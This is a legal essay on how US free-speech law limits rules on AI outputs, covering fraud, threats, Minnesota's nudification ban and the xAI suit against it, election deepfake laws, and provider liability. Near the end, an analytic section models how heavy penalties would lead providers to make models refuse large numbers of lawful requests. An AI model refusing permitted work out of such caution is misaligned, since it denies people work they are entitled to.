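Fraud is the exception that matters most for AI misuse. In a 2003 case about charity fundraisers, the Supreme Court said that fraud under Illinois law requires a defendant to knowingly make a false statement about something material, intend it to mislead the listener, and succeed in misleading them. Federal wire fraud, which covers schemes that use phones or the internet, requires a scheme to obtain money or property, but the scheme doesn't have to succeed. An AI output by itself can supply only the false statement, because nobody has tried to mislead anyone until a person presents that statement to someone as true.

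The Supreme Court decided *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) by distinguishing a lie from a fraud. Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, introduced himself at a meeting as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor. He had never served. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, whatever the reason.

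The Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three. Four of the six justices held that falsity alone does not remove protection, and warned that the government could otherwise list subjects on which it would punish false statements. The other two applied a less strict test but also found the Act too broad. The four said the state may punish lies told to obtain money or something else of value, such as a job, and contrasted these with Alvarez's boast. Congress followed that distinction in a 2013 law against lying about decorations to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

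Someone who posts an AI-generated photograph of himself receiving a medal is therefore in much the same position as Alvarez. But if he sends it to a veterans' charity to get a grant, he commits fraud. Lies can be punished even when the liar gains nothing, as in perjury and defamation, but those wrongs also involve a specific harm beyond the falsehood. A general ban on generating false statements would have no such limit, so a state could not defend it with the fraud exception.

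### One letter, four uses

Suppose a user asks a model to write a letter from "your bank". The letter says the bank has noticed a suspicious payment and will close the account unless the customer confirms a password through a link within 24 hours. The table shows four things the user might do with the letter without changing a word.

| Use of the letter | Meant to deceive the reader? | Meant to take money or property? | Likely result in the United States |
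|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the bank sends it to its own staff to see who clicks | Yes | No | Lawful |
| Fiction: a novelist prints it in a thriller | No | No | Lawful, and protected as speech |
| Draft: the user saves it and sends it to nobody | Perhaps later | Perhaps later | Usually no crime yet |
| Message: the user sends it to customers to empty their accounts | Yes | Yes | Fraud |

The training exercise comes close to fraud. The bank knows that the letter is false, wants its employees to believe it and succeeds with some of them. It lacks only a plan to take anything from them. If the person running the exercise kept the passwords and used them to steal, the same letter would be a means of fraud. The novelist makes money from the letter, but readers pay for a story and know that the letter is invented.

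The draft is the hardest case because American criminal law does not generally punish intention alone, and the writer may have done little more than intend to rob people. A conviction for attempt usually requires a substantial step towards the crime, and a letter saved on a laptop probably falls short. A copy of the bank's website, a list of customers' addresses and an account in a false name would make the prosecution's case much stronger. A prosecutor might also argue that the wire fraud statute could cover the request to an online model, because the request was itself a transmission that furthered the scheme. That argument would require proof that the user already had the scheme in mind.

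English law allows punishment earlier. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to possess an article, including electronic data, for use in fraud. The saved letter could therefore be enough for a conviction. The prosecution would have to prove that the user meant it for a fraud, so a novelist with an identical file would commit no offence.

Once the user sends the letter to customers, it is the means of committing the fraud, and the First Amendment is no defence. Federal prosecutors can bring a charge even if every recipient deletes it. An output rule that barred models from writing such letters would apply before users had put them to different uses, and would stop the bank's trainers and the novelist along with the thief.

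### Threats

A true threat is a statement that conveys a serious intention to commit unlawful violence, not a joke or an exaggeration. The speaker doesn't have to plan to carry it out, because the fear it causes is itself a harm. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court decided what a speaker must have known to be punished for a true threat. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and others expressed a wish that she would die.

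A Colorado jury convicted him under a test that considered only how a reasonable person would understand the messages. The Supreme Court found this insufficient. According to the news site SCOTUSblog, Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people would hold back harmless remarks if a misunderstanding could send them to jail. But she required proof only that the speaker was reckless, not that he wanted to frighten anyone. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* describes recklessness here as being aware that others could regard the statements as threatening violence and making them anyway.

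A model may generate the line "I know where you live and I'm coming tonight" for a screenwriter. The output alone has no recipient and no speaker who is aware of how a recipient might take it. If a man sends the line to his former partner, he supplies both. The bank letter is not a true threat even when the thief sends it, because closing an account isn't violence.

The recklessness standard could be harder to apply to automated messages. Suppose a man tells an AI agent to keep writing to a woman until she answers, never reads what it sends, and the messages become menacing. If he didn't realise this could happen, he was careless but not reckless. His defence would be much weaker if she had complained and he had left the agent running.

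### Incitement and solicitation

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television crew to a rally and told the camera that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when three conditions hold:

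- The speaker intends to produce lawless action.
- The action is imminent.
- The speech is likely to produce it.

A bare output meets none of these conditions, since it has no speaker with that intent and no audience to act on it. Publishing it often changes less than one might expect. If someone posts an AI-written essay arguing that people should one day burn down tax offices, he may well want them to do it, but the burning is not imminent. (Publishing instructions for a crime raises a separate dispute, because instructions can help a reader without urging anything.)

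Solicitation, by contrast, does not require imminence. Helaman Hansen falsely told non-citizens that they could become American citizens if American adults adopted them. More than 450 people paid him, some as much as $10,000. A jury convicted him of fraud and of violating a federal law against encouraging or inducing a non-citizen to live in the country illegally. He argued that the second law was far too broad because the ordinary meaning of "encouraging" might include telling an undocumented relative to stay.

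In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court avoided that result by reading the law narrowly, and upheld it by seven votes to two. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority treated "encourage or induce" as technical terms for two old crimes, solicitation and facilitation. Solicitation is intentionally encouraging someone to commit a specific unlawful act, and facilitation is helping a wrongdoer while intending to further the offence.

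The bank letter can become part of either crime before any customer sees it. Suppose its author emails it to a friend with 500 addresses and proposes that the friend send it out and share the proceeds. The email is solicitation even if the friend refuses, and if the friend goes ahead, the author has also helped commit a fraud. Writing the letter alone is neither crime, because it doesn't involve the intent that both require or an accomplice to encourage or help. A provider helps in a sense whenever its model writes such a letter, but the provider rarely knows of the particular fraud, let alone wants it to succeed.

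The state may punish someone for soliciting a crime planned for next month but not for advocating one, and the reason isn't obvious. *Freedom of Speech and Criminal Solicitation*, a law review article, says that *Hansen* left this question unanswered. One explanation is that a request to commit a specific crime works more like an order placed with a supplier than like an argument. This fits Volokh's (2023) brief in *Hansen*, which treated the *Giboney* exception as the basis for punishing solicitation. But some speech falls between solicitation and advocacy. Suppose someone publishes an AI-written post asking his followers to burn down a named warehouse next month. The act is specific but not imminent, so a prosecutor would call the post solicitation, while the defence would call it advocacy and rely on *Brandenburg*.

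### When the state calls speech "conduct"

A legislature might hope to avoid all these elements by describing what it forbids as conduct. The federal law at issue in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) forbids giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to designated foreign terrorist organisations. A human-rights group wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the law regulated conduct and burdened speech only incidentally.

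The Supreme Court disagreed, because whether the group broke the law depended on what it said to the PKK. The government therefore had to defend the ban on this training as a restriction on speech, and the Court upheld it by six votes to three. The majority accepted that even peaceful help could free a violent organisation's resources for attacks and make it look more legitimate. It also relied on the law leaving people free to speak in the PKK's favour independently. The decision is more useful for rules against assisting particular dangerous groups than for rules that ban a whole subject.

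In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the 2026 case about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise refused to treat a counsellor's words as conduct. The lower courts had done so and applied the weakest test. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion describes two situations in which a burden on speech does count as incidental:

- The law restricts speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct. An offer to sell contraband is an example.
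- The law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. A ban on outdoor fires still applies to a protester who burns a flag.

Colorado's ban fitted neither description in the counsellor's case. Her clients could lawfully try to change their attractions or behaviour, and Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give them the same advice. The ban also favoured one viewpoint, because it let her help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

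Colorado compared its ban to malpractice law, under which patients can sue over what a therapist says. The Court replied that a malpractice claim requires proof of an injury caused by a breach of duty, whereas under the ban counsellors could be fined and lose their licences for their words alone. The same reasoning favours AI rules that require proof of harm over rules that apply as soon as certain words appear.

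Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that states have long regulated medical care and that some care consists of talking. Kagan joined the majority but wrote separately, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, that a law restricting a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question and might not face strict scrutiny. A ban on instructions for making nerve agents fits that description better than Colorado's ban does, because it favours no side in a public debate. However, only two justices signed Kagan's opinion, and they were discussing health care.

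NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies that often challenges state laws, treats *Chiles* as ending this "labeling game" in online speech cases too. If courts accept that outputs are speech, a state will struggle to defend a ban on generating political satire by calling generation a product function. But the ruling doesn't protect the thief with the bank letter. Fraud laws don't rely on such a label, because the state can prove a plan to take the customers' money.

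### The circularity objection

*Giboney* removes protection from speech that is part of a crime, but legislatures decide what counts as a crime. A state could make it an offence to generate an unflattering picture of the governor, and then argue that any such picture is speech integral to that offence. This reasoning would justify any censorship law. Alvarez would also have lost under it, because his lie was integral to the offence of lying about medals.

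The usual reply is that the crime must be something other than the speech. Volokh argued in a 2016 law review article that the exception cannot cover speech merely because the challenged law forbids it. In *Chiles*, the Court likewise required the speech to have a close causal connection to "separately unlawful conduct". The separate crime in *Giboney* was the agreement not to sell ice, which Missouri could have punished even if nobody had held up a placard. For the bank letter, the separate crime is the theft of the customers' money.

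One can apply the reply by imagining that the law against the speech is repealed and asking whether the speech would still help anyone do something illegal. The picture of the governor would not, and neither would most imitated voices. A state that bans imitating anyone's voice without consent therefore cannot rely on *Giboney* and has to justify the ban another way.

The reply works against the crudest laws, but legislatures keep some power to punish speech because they also decide which other acts are illegal. A state might make it an offence to attend a protest without a permit and then prosecute people who post the time and place. The posts would be closely connected to a separate offence, but *Giboney* requires a valid statute, so a court would have to ask whether the permit rule was itself constitutional.

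The question is harder when the act encouraged is unlawful but not criminal. Hansen argued that the state cannot make it a crime to encourage a civil violation, which is what living in the United States without permission often is. The Court did not decide the point, because the law had enough valid applications without those cases. In *Chiles* it gave "a traditional crime" as its example of separately unlawful conduct, but did not say whether a civil wrong could also qualify. A state would therefore have a much weaker case for punishing people who use AI to encourage breaches of a minor regulation than for prosecuting fraud.

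## Laws that forbid too much: overbreadth and narrow drafting

A state may punish fraud, threats or sexual abuse, but it can still lose in court if its law also covers people who did none of these things. A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its lawful applications. Output rules are especially prone to overbreadth because they apply before anyone knows how a person will use the output. Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, House File (HF) 1606, is a good test case because hardly anyone disputes its aim, and legislators voted for it 197 to 1.

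### Overbreadth, vagueness and less restrictive means

In 1999 Congress made it a crime to sell depictions of animal cruelty, aiming to stop "crush videos", in which people torture small animals for viewers' sexual gratification. But the law covered any commercial depiction of an animal being wounded or killed if the act was illegal where the depiction was sold, so selling a hunting magazine could be a crime in a place that bans hunting. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck the law down 8–1 because the market for hunting magazines and videos was far larger than the market for crush videos. Congress passed a narrower law within months.

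Vagueness is a different defect from overbreadth. A law is vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, as with a ban on "improper" pictures. A ban on every realistic image of a real person in swimwear would be clear but badly overbroad.

A law can also fail strict scrutiny if a less restrictive alternative would achieve the government's goal at least as well. This test compares the law with its alternatives, whereas overbreadth analysis compares the law's unconstitutional applications with its legitimate ones. A federal law of the 1990s required cable companies to scramble sexual channels completely or show them only late at night. The Supreme Court struck it down in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) because households that objected could ask their cable company to block the channels.

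### Facial and as-applied challenges

In an as-applied challenge, someone argues that the state can't apply a law to what he did. If he wins, the law stays in force for others. A facial challenge asks the court to strike the law down for everyone. Outside free-speech cases, the challenger normally has to show that the law has no valid applications. In First Amendment cases, courts allow a facial challenge on the easier ground of overbreadth, because people who fear prosecution may keep quiet and never challenge the law themselves.

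Suppose a law covers 1,000 images a day, of which 950 are unprotected and 50 are lawful. A facial challenge would probably fail, and the people who made the 50 lawful images would have to bring as-applied challenges. If 500 of the images were lawful, a facial challenge would probably succeed. Courts have never fixed a threshold, and they rarely have figures like these. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court told lower courts to work out a law's full range of applications before weighing the unconstitutional ones against the rest, which makes facial challenges harder to win. A court may also uphold a law by reading it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Hansen* with the ban on encouraging illegal residence.

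### What HF 1606 forbids

HF 1606 forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify an image or nudifying one for them. It also bans advertising such a service. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual damages, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" by two conditions. The process must alter or generate a picture of an identifiable person so that it shows "an intimate part not depicted" in the unaltered original. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person pictured.

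The act takes its list of intimate parts from the state's criminal law on sexual contact, which names the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025). That list makes sense for unwanted touching, since stroking a stranger's inner thigh is a serious wrong, but less sense for pictures, since anyone can see inner thighs at a swimming pool.

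Four invented examples show how far the text extends.

A user might upload a photograph of a friend in a suit and ask for a picture of him on a beach. If the new picture shows him in swimming trunks, his inner thighs and chest will be bare, and viewers could easily believe that they are his. Read literally, the act would cover this picture. Its list of body parts refers to the breast "of a human being", so his chest may count as well. According to Gizmodo, xAI makes a similar point in its lawsuit with an AI image of two politicians, JB Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

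Suppose a woman uses a clothes shop's virtual fitting room to see herself in a bikini. She would be very unlikely to sue the shop, but the attorney general could still seek a penalty because the law has no exception for consent.

A man uses an AI tool to turn a photograph of a colleague into a nude image, looks at it and deletes it without sharing it. The tool's provider is liable as soon as the tool makes the image.

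A surgeon might show a patient a picture of how her breast could look after reconstruction. Because the act has no medical exception, it covers the picture if she can be identified from her face or from a name displayed with it. The act would not cover an anonymous drawing in a textbook.

The act does exempt services that require a user's technical skill. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the Minnesota House, describes the requirement as the substantial application of technological or artistic skill by a human who directs the output. The surgeon could therefore edit the photograph by hand. But the exemption may be narrower than it looks, because it depends on the skill the service requires, not the skill the user applies. An artist who spends a day refining one image in Grok does not benefit, because Grok can also produce an image from a single sentence. Even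 conventional editing software may lose the exemption if it adds a button that does the work automatically.

An earlier draft, a February amendment published by the Minnesota House of Representatives (2026), was narrower on this point. It covered an intimate part only if AI or another automated process had created it "without substantial human intervention", so the artist might have escaped liability. The legislature dropped that clause and enacted the exemption for services instead. Returning to the draft would not help with the four examples, because it used the same list of body parts and also had no requirement about consent, knowledge or sharing.

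### Minnesota's defence

The state answered most of these points in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It doesn't deny that the act can cover a man in swimming trunks. It argues that the act protects people from being shown in ways they did not choose, rather than from nudity as such. A competitive swimmer has chosen to appear in a Speedo, but the state thinks a tool that puts a fully clothed man in one injures his dignity. If the list of body parts is too broad, the state adds, the Minnesota Supreme Court could narrow it, and the federal court should ask it for a ruling before striking anything down.

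This account of the harm is coherent, but it fits some people better than others. The act makes no distinction between a schoolgirl whose classmates use AI to depict her in a bikini and a governor whom a satirist depicts in a boxing ring, although the schoolgirl has suffered a real injury and the governor has a much weaker complaint.

On satire, the state replies that the act does not cover parody because nobody would mistake it for fact. This argument works for a picture of a politician with a cartoon strongman's body, but less well for a photorealistic picture of him in boxing trunks. Viewers may know that the fight never happened and still believe that the picture shows his real chest, which is all the act requires. The state also argues that the satirist can make the same picture in Photoshop, and that it would be easier to recognise as fake.

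The state similarly argues that a consenting adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. It relies on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court considered a ban on software that unlocks copy-protected DVDs. The plaintiffs said the ban would stop a teacher from extracting a clip for a lesson. The court replied that the teacher could put the disc in a player and fast-forward. The comparison holds for many consenting adults, but not for the surgeon's patient, who can't yet photograph how her body will look after surgery.

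The state also argues more broadly that HF 1606 regulates conduct because it concerns a feature of a tool. It compares the feature with computer code for 3D-printed guns, which another appeals court had treated as non-expressive that year. If the state is right, the act faces intermediate scrutiny at most. However, whether a provider has broken the act depends on what the picture shows. The Supreme Court refused in *Chiles* to let Colorado treat a counsellor's words as conduct, so a court may give little weight to the claim that HF 1606 regulates conduct.

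Minnesota's best argument concerns proportion. Many applications of the act are plainly valid, including those against sexual images of children, obscenity and, under a 2020 Minnesota Supreme Court decision, intimate images shared without consent. xAI itself has reported more than 70,000 cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026. xAI gives a few examples of lawful pictures and says there are many more, without counting them. Since *Moody*, a challenger has had to show more than that. The state's figures are also incomplete, because the estimate that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days does not, as the state cites it, separate nudity from swimwear, and the dispute about the act's breadth is largely about swimwear.

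xAI argues that existing laws against sharing such images restrict less speech. Minnesota compares relying on them with putting out buckets instead of fixing the leak. Somebody has to find the picture before a platform can remove it, and more than half of victims don't know who made theirs, according to testimony the state cites. The state also says that xAI has no free-speech interest of its own and can't represent its users, since it forbids them to nudify real people and has sued some who did. That is a fair point about users who want to undress a colleague. It is weaker for users who want beach pictures or satire, because xAI's interests and theirs largely coincide.

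### Images made but never shared

The colleague's deleted picture raises the question of whether a state may ban an image that only its maker will see. Minnesota says the injury occurs when the tool makes the image. Three women told a House committee that a man they had trusted for years had made images of them and dozens of others this way. One was afraid to leave her house for weeks, and another missed two months of work. One said she would have to tell prospective employers about the images because she didn't know where the images were. A victim can suffer this fear even if the man never shared them.

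The leading case on fabricated sexual images is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had banned images that appeared to show minors in sexually explicit conduct, even if no real child was involved. The Supreme Court had allowed bans on real child pornography mainly because making it abuses a child. It held that this reason did not apply to images made entirely by computer or with youthful-looking adults. The government argued that such images might encourage abusers or help them groom children. The Court found that link too indirect and noted that the ban could cover film versions of *Romeo and Juliet*.

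*Ashcroft* helps xAI less than it may seem. The same federal law also covered innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual. Nobody had challenged that provision, and the Court remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children. HF 1606 likewise applies only to identifiable people. *Ashcroft* would count heavily against a ban on realistic nudes of people who don't exist, but the Minnesota act does not ban those images.

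In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors said that a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, had used Stable Diffusion to generate thousands of obscene images of minors who did not exist, and had sent some to a teenage boy. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images but let the other charges, including producing and distributing them, go ahead. The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the possession of obscene material at home. That protection does not extend to pornography made with real children. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit.

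The dismissal is a warning to legislatures that want to punish people for keeping fabricated images to themselves, but it helps providers less. Someone who runs a model on his own computer may not need anyone else's help, whereas Grok's users receive each image from xAI. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to extend *Stanley* to a right to supply obscene material to willing adults, so a state could have more freedom to stop a company from making an image than to punish a user for keeping it. Neither *Ashcroft* nor *Anderegg* settles whether a picture of a real, clothed adult that is never shown to anyone else injures that adult enough to justify a ban.

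### The lawsuit so far

No court has yet issued a reasoned ruling on whether HF 1606 is constitutional. xAI sued on 27 July 2026 and asked for emergency relief two days later. In an *Order* of 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank (2026) refused a temporary restraining order because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the act and had asked for relief only three days before it took effect on 1 August.

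In a statement filed on 18 August, the US Justice Department argued that the act goes further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. News reports described the department as backing xAI, but it took no side on whether the judge should block the act, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. Gizmodo reports that the department warned in particular of a patchwork of state rules. This argument is mainly about who should regulate AI, and it would also apply to a narrowly drafted state law.

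On 4 September Frank refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the act for the rest of the lawsuit. He relied mainly on xAI's delay and its failure to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment couldn't put right. He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not decide the First Amendment question or, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, discuss how likely xAI was to win on it.

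xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted an injunction that stops the state from enforcing the act for now, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a CBS Minnesota report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought that the act was probably unconstitutional. They may also have disagreed with Frank about the delay, which xAI disputed on appeal. There appears to have been no further ruling by early December 2026.

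The act had changed Grok before the Eighth Circuit intervened. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and added location-based controls. The company also reported moderating over 10% more image-editing prompts from Minnesota users. Frank considered these changes when deciding whether xAI needed emergency relief.

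The extra moderation could be evidence of overbreadth. xAI says it already forbade nude and sexualised images of real people without consent, so some of the newly moderated prompts may have been for pictures it considered harmless, such as the one of the friend on the beach. Alternatively, its old filter may have missed many abusive requests that the new one catches. A sample of the prompts would show which explanation is right and give the courts some of the evidence on proportionality that both sides lack.

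### Election deepfakes

Laws against election deepfakes are harder to defend in court because they restrict political speech. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed new laws on election deepfakes, which Kohls challenged in court.

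One of the laws, AB 2839, forbade people to distribute materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote. It was in some ways carefully drafted. It applied only to people who did so knowingly and with "malice", which meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. Parody was lawful if it carried a label, but the label had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, and Kohls said it would fill his whole screen.

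In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". He thought that other people could expose a fake by answering it, which would restrict less speech. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839. He also ruled against AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The ruling on AB 2655 thus offers little guidance on how much speech a state may restrict.

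A commentator on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota probably had a stronger case for its nudification ban than California did for its election law, because intimate images are further from the political speech that courts protect most. That seems right for most of the images HF 1606 covers, but not for images of politicians in sumo belts, which are closer to political speech.

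Montana lost a case over its own election-deepfake law in September 2026. That law had a viewpoint problem, meaning that it penalised one side of a debate and spared the other. AB 2839 shows how this can happen. It covered fakes of a candidate that were likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of election. A fake video of a senator taking a bribe could therefore be illegal, while a fake of the same senator rescuing a child from a river would be lawful, although both would deceive voters. Courts almost never uphold laws that favour a viewpoint.

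A legislature could treat both sides equally by banning flattering fakes as well, but the law would then forbid more speech and be easier to attack as overbroad. The legislature could instead ban only specific false statements that do the same damage whoever benefits, such as a fake recording of an election official announcing the wrong polling day. That would leave most political deepfakes legal.

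Minnesota's election law, passed in 2023, avoids AB 2839's wording. According to a summary by the Minnesota House of Representatives, it applies when a fake appears authentic, the person depicted has not consented, and someone disseminates it within 90 days of an election with intent to influence the result. The law covers flattering fakes too, but candidates can consent to those and refuse consent to critical ones, so in practice it may still favour praise over criticism.

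Kohls also challenged this law, with less success than in California. The trial judge refused an injunction in January 2025, partly because the law did not cover his videos, which a reasonable viewer would recognise as parody. The judge also found that a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long. The Eighth Circuit upheld the decision in 2026. In opposing xAI, Minnesota now cites the case on parody and on the need to show irreparable harm. Frank cited the trial judge's ruling on delay when he refused xAI a temporary order in July.

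X Corp., which runs the social network X, is challenging the same law in a separate case, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment, conflicts with Section 230 and is too vague for a platform to apply. The vagueness complaint is understandable, because a moderator would have to judge whether a clip looks authentic, whether the candidate agreed to it and what the person who posted it intended. A platform that can't answer these questions may remove anything doubtful, including lawful satire. No court appears to have decided yet whether the law is constitutional.

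### Drafting a narrower law

Minnesota already has a narrower law on sexual deepfakes, also from 2023. The Minnesota Legislature's *604.32 Cause of Action for Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake* (2025) lets a person sue someone who shared a realistic sexual deepfake of her, knowing she had not consented to its public dissemination. The table applies this law and HF 1606 to the four examples.

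| Image | HF 1606 | 2023 deepfake law |
|---|---|---|
| Clothed man shown in swimming trunks | Covered | Covered only if someone shares it knowing he did not consent, and only because his nipples show |
| Woman who asks to see herself in a bikini | Covered | Not covered |
| Colleague's nudified picture, never shared | Covered | Not covered |
| Surgeon's picture of a patient | Covered | Exempt if used in treatment and protected from further sharing |

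The result in the first row depends heavily on definitions. The 2023 law omits the inner thigh but includes an exposed nipple without specifying that it must be a woman's. A third Minnesota statute, *617.292 Definitions*, defines nudity as uncovered genitals, pubic area or buttocks, or an uncovered female breast below the top of the nipple. Under that definition, neither the man in trunks nor a woman in an ordinary bikini is nude.

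A knowledge requirement protects people who make honest mistakes, such as sharing a fake they believe is real. It can't save a law whose subject is too broad, as AB 2839 showed. HF 1606 has no knowledge requirement, and whether the Constitution permits that for providers is a separate dispute.

If a law applies only when consent is lacking, it no longer covers the fitting room or the surgeon's patient. This requirement is easier to apply to people than to companies. Someone who shares a picture of his former partner usually knows whether she agreed. A provider sees only an uploaded photograph and cannot easily tell whether the woman in it is the user, the user's wife or a stranger, so it will probably refuse all such photographs if it must be certain.

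A law that covers only published images is closest to the laws on genuine intimate photographs that state supreme courts have upheld. But if the man who made images of dozens of women never showed them to anyone, or if nobody can prove that he did, the 2023 law gives those women no claim. Other bills introduced in Minnesota in 2026 took a middle course. *HF 5114* would have made it a crime to nudify an image of another person, and a second bill covered nonconsensual creation as well as dissemination. Both would have applied to unshared images, but they would have been more vulnerable than the 2023 law to arguments based on *Stanley*.

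A legislature can also make harm, or an intention to cause it, part of the offence. Minnesota's criminal deepfake statute has a usable standard in its definition of harassment, which is an act that would substantially affect a reasonable person's safety, security or privacy. Such a requirement would protect the satirist with the boxing governor. It would also let offenders dispute the charge, because a man who shares a fake among friends may say he meant it as a joke.

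Minnesota's 2023 law lists exceptions for police investigations, reports of unlawful conduct, medical treatment, court proceedings, research and education, and matters of public interest. The last two require a clear statement that the image is a deepfake. This requirement works for a news programme but less well for a satirist, who may feel that a label spoils the joke. However, Minnesota does not require an oversized label, as California does.

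Most of these limits depend on facts that arise after a model has generated the picture, or that the provider can't see. A filter can, however, check a picture against the list of body parts. The simplest way to fix HF 1606 would therefore be to replace the sexual-contact definition with the narrower definition of nudity. This would allow the fitting room and the beach picture and still cover the colleague's nudified photograph, though the surgeon would still need an exception.

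## When the maker of a tool answers for its users

A law that makes providers pay for their users' wrongdoing can restrict outputs without mentioning them. It resembles a conduct-based rule because the provider owes nothing until a user does something harmful. But a provider can do little about how people use an output once they have it, so it will make the model refuse any request that might lead to a penalty, including many from people who mean no harm. Provider liability therefore falls between the two approaches. How close it comes to a content-based rule depends on the size of the penalty and on what the provider must have known or intended to be liable.

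### The arithmetic of refusing

Suppose Minnesota always collects HF 1606's maximum penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful use, and a provider loses 5 cents when it wrongly refuses a lawful request. One missed image then costs the provider as much as 10 million wrongful refusals. It does best to refuse whenever

p × L > (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance that the request would produce an unlawful image, L is the penalty and c is the cost of a wrongful refusal. With these figures, the provider should refuse any request that has more than about a one in ten million chance of producing an unlawful image.

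Real penalties are less certain. If the state penalises one missed image in a thousand, the expected cost of a miss is $500, and it is worth refusing up to 10,000 lawful requests to avoid one miss. Lost customers also discourage refusals. If one refusal in a hundred loses the provider a subscriber worth $100, each refusal costs about $1, and it is worth refusing only about 500 lawful requests to avoid a miss.

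Whether this is too much caution depends on the harm. Suppose an abusive image does $20,000 of damage and a lawful picture is worth $1 to the person who wants it. Refusing up to 20,000 lawful requests to prevent one abusive image would then be worthwhile. But the provider loses only 5 cents for each lawful request it refuses, so if it were certain to face a $500,000 penalty for the abusive image, it would refuse up to 10 million. Even if the penalty were cut to $20,000, it would still refuse up to 400,000.

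With no liability at all, the provider instead refuses too few requests. The victim bears the $20,000 loss, the provider loses 5 cents by refusing, and only its conscience and reputation give it a reason to refuse anything.

### Four standards of liability

Legislatures can also adjust the incentive by changing what a claimant or the state has to prove. The table applies four standards to a provider whose user makes a fake nude of a colleague.

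| Standard | When the provider is liable | What a cautious provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whenever its tool makes the image | Refuses anything doubtful, or withdraws the feature |
| Negligence | When it left out a reasonable precaution | Tests the tool, runs good filters and keeps records of both |
| Knowledge | When it knew what this user was doing and kept serving him | Investigates complaints and closes accounts |
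| Intent | When it wanted users to make such images | Avoids designing or advertising the tool for abuse |

Under strict liability, even the most careful provider pays for every image that gets past its filter. A large company may be able to absorb that cost, but a small one may have to stop offering image editing.

Under a negligence rule, a provider is liable only if it fails to take reasonable care. Suppose a better filter would cost $300,000 a year, counting the lawful pictures it would block, and prevent $1 million of harm. A provider that does without it is probably negligent. If the filter would cost $2 million, the provider can do without it and owes nothing for the images that get through. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence suits general-purpose models best, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.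 Its weakness is that a provider may not learn what counted as reasonable until a jury decides.

A knowledge standard interferes least with requests from people the provider doesn't know, but it can give the provider a reason not to look at what its users do. Legislatures can reduce this incentive by making a provider liable if it had reason to know. An intent standard is the easiest for providers to meet. It applies to someone who sells an app for making fake nude images of classmates, but to almost no provider of a general-purpose tool.

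Some forms of strict liability are milder than Minnesota's. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes an EU directive that treats AI systems as products and extends strict liability to them. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026. The claimant must show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it would not help the grandmother defrauded by an imitated voice.

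### The bookseller precedent

American free-speech law limits how far a legislature can go towards strict liability. In the leading precedent, *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction under a strict-liability city ordinance. California had compared the ordinance to food law, under which a seller of contaminated food can be guilty however careful he was.

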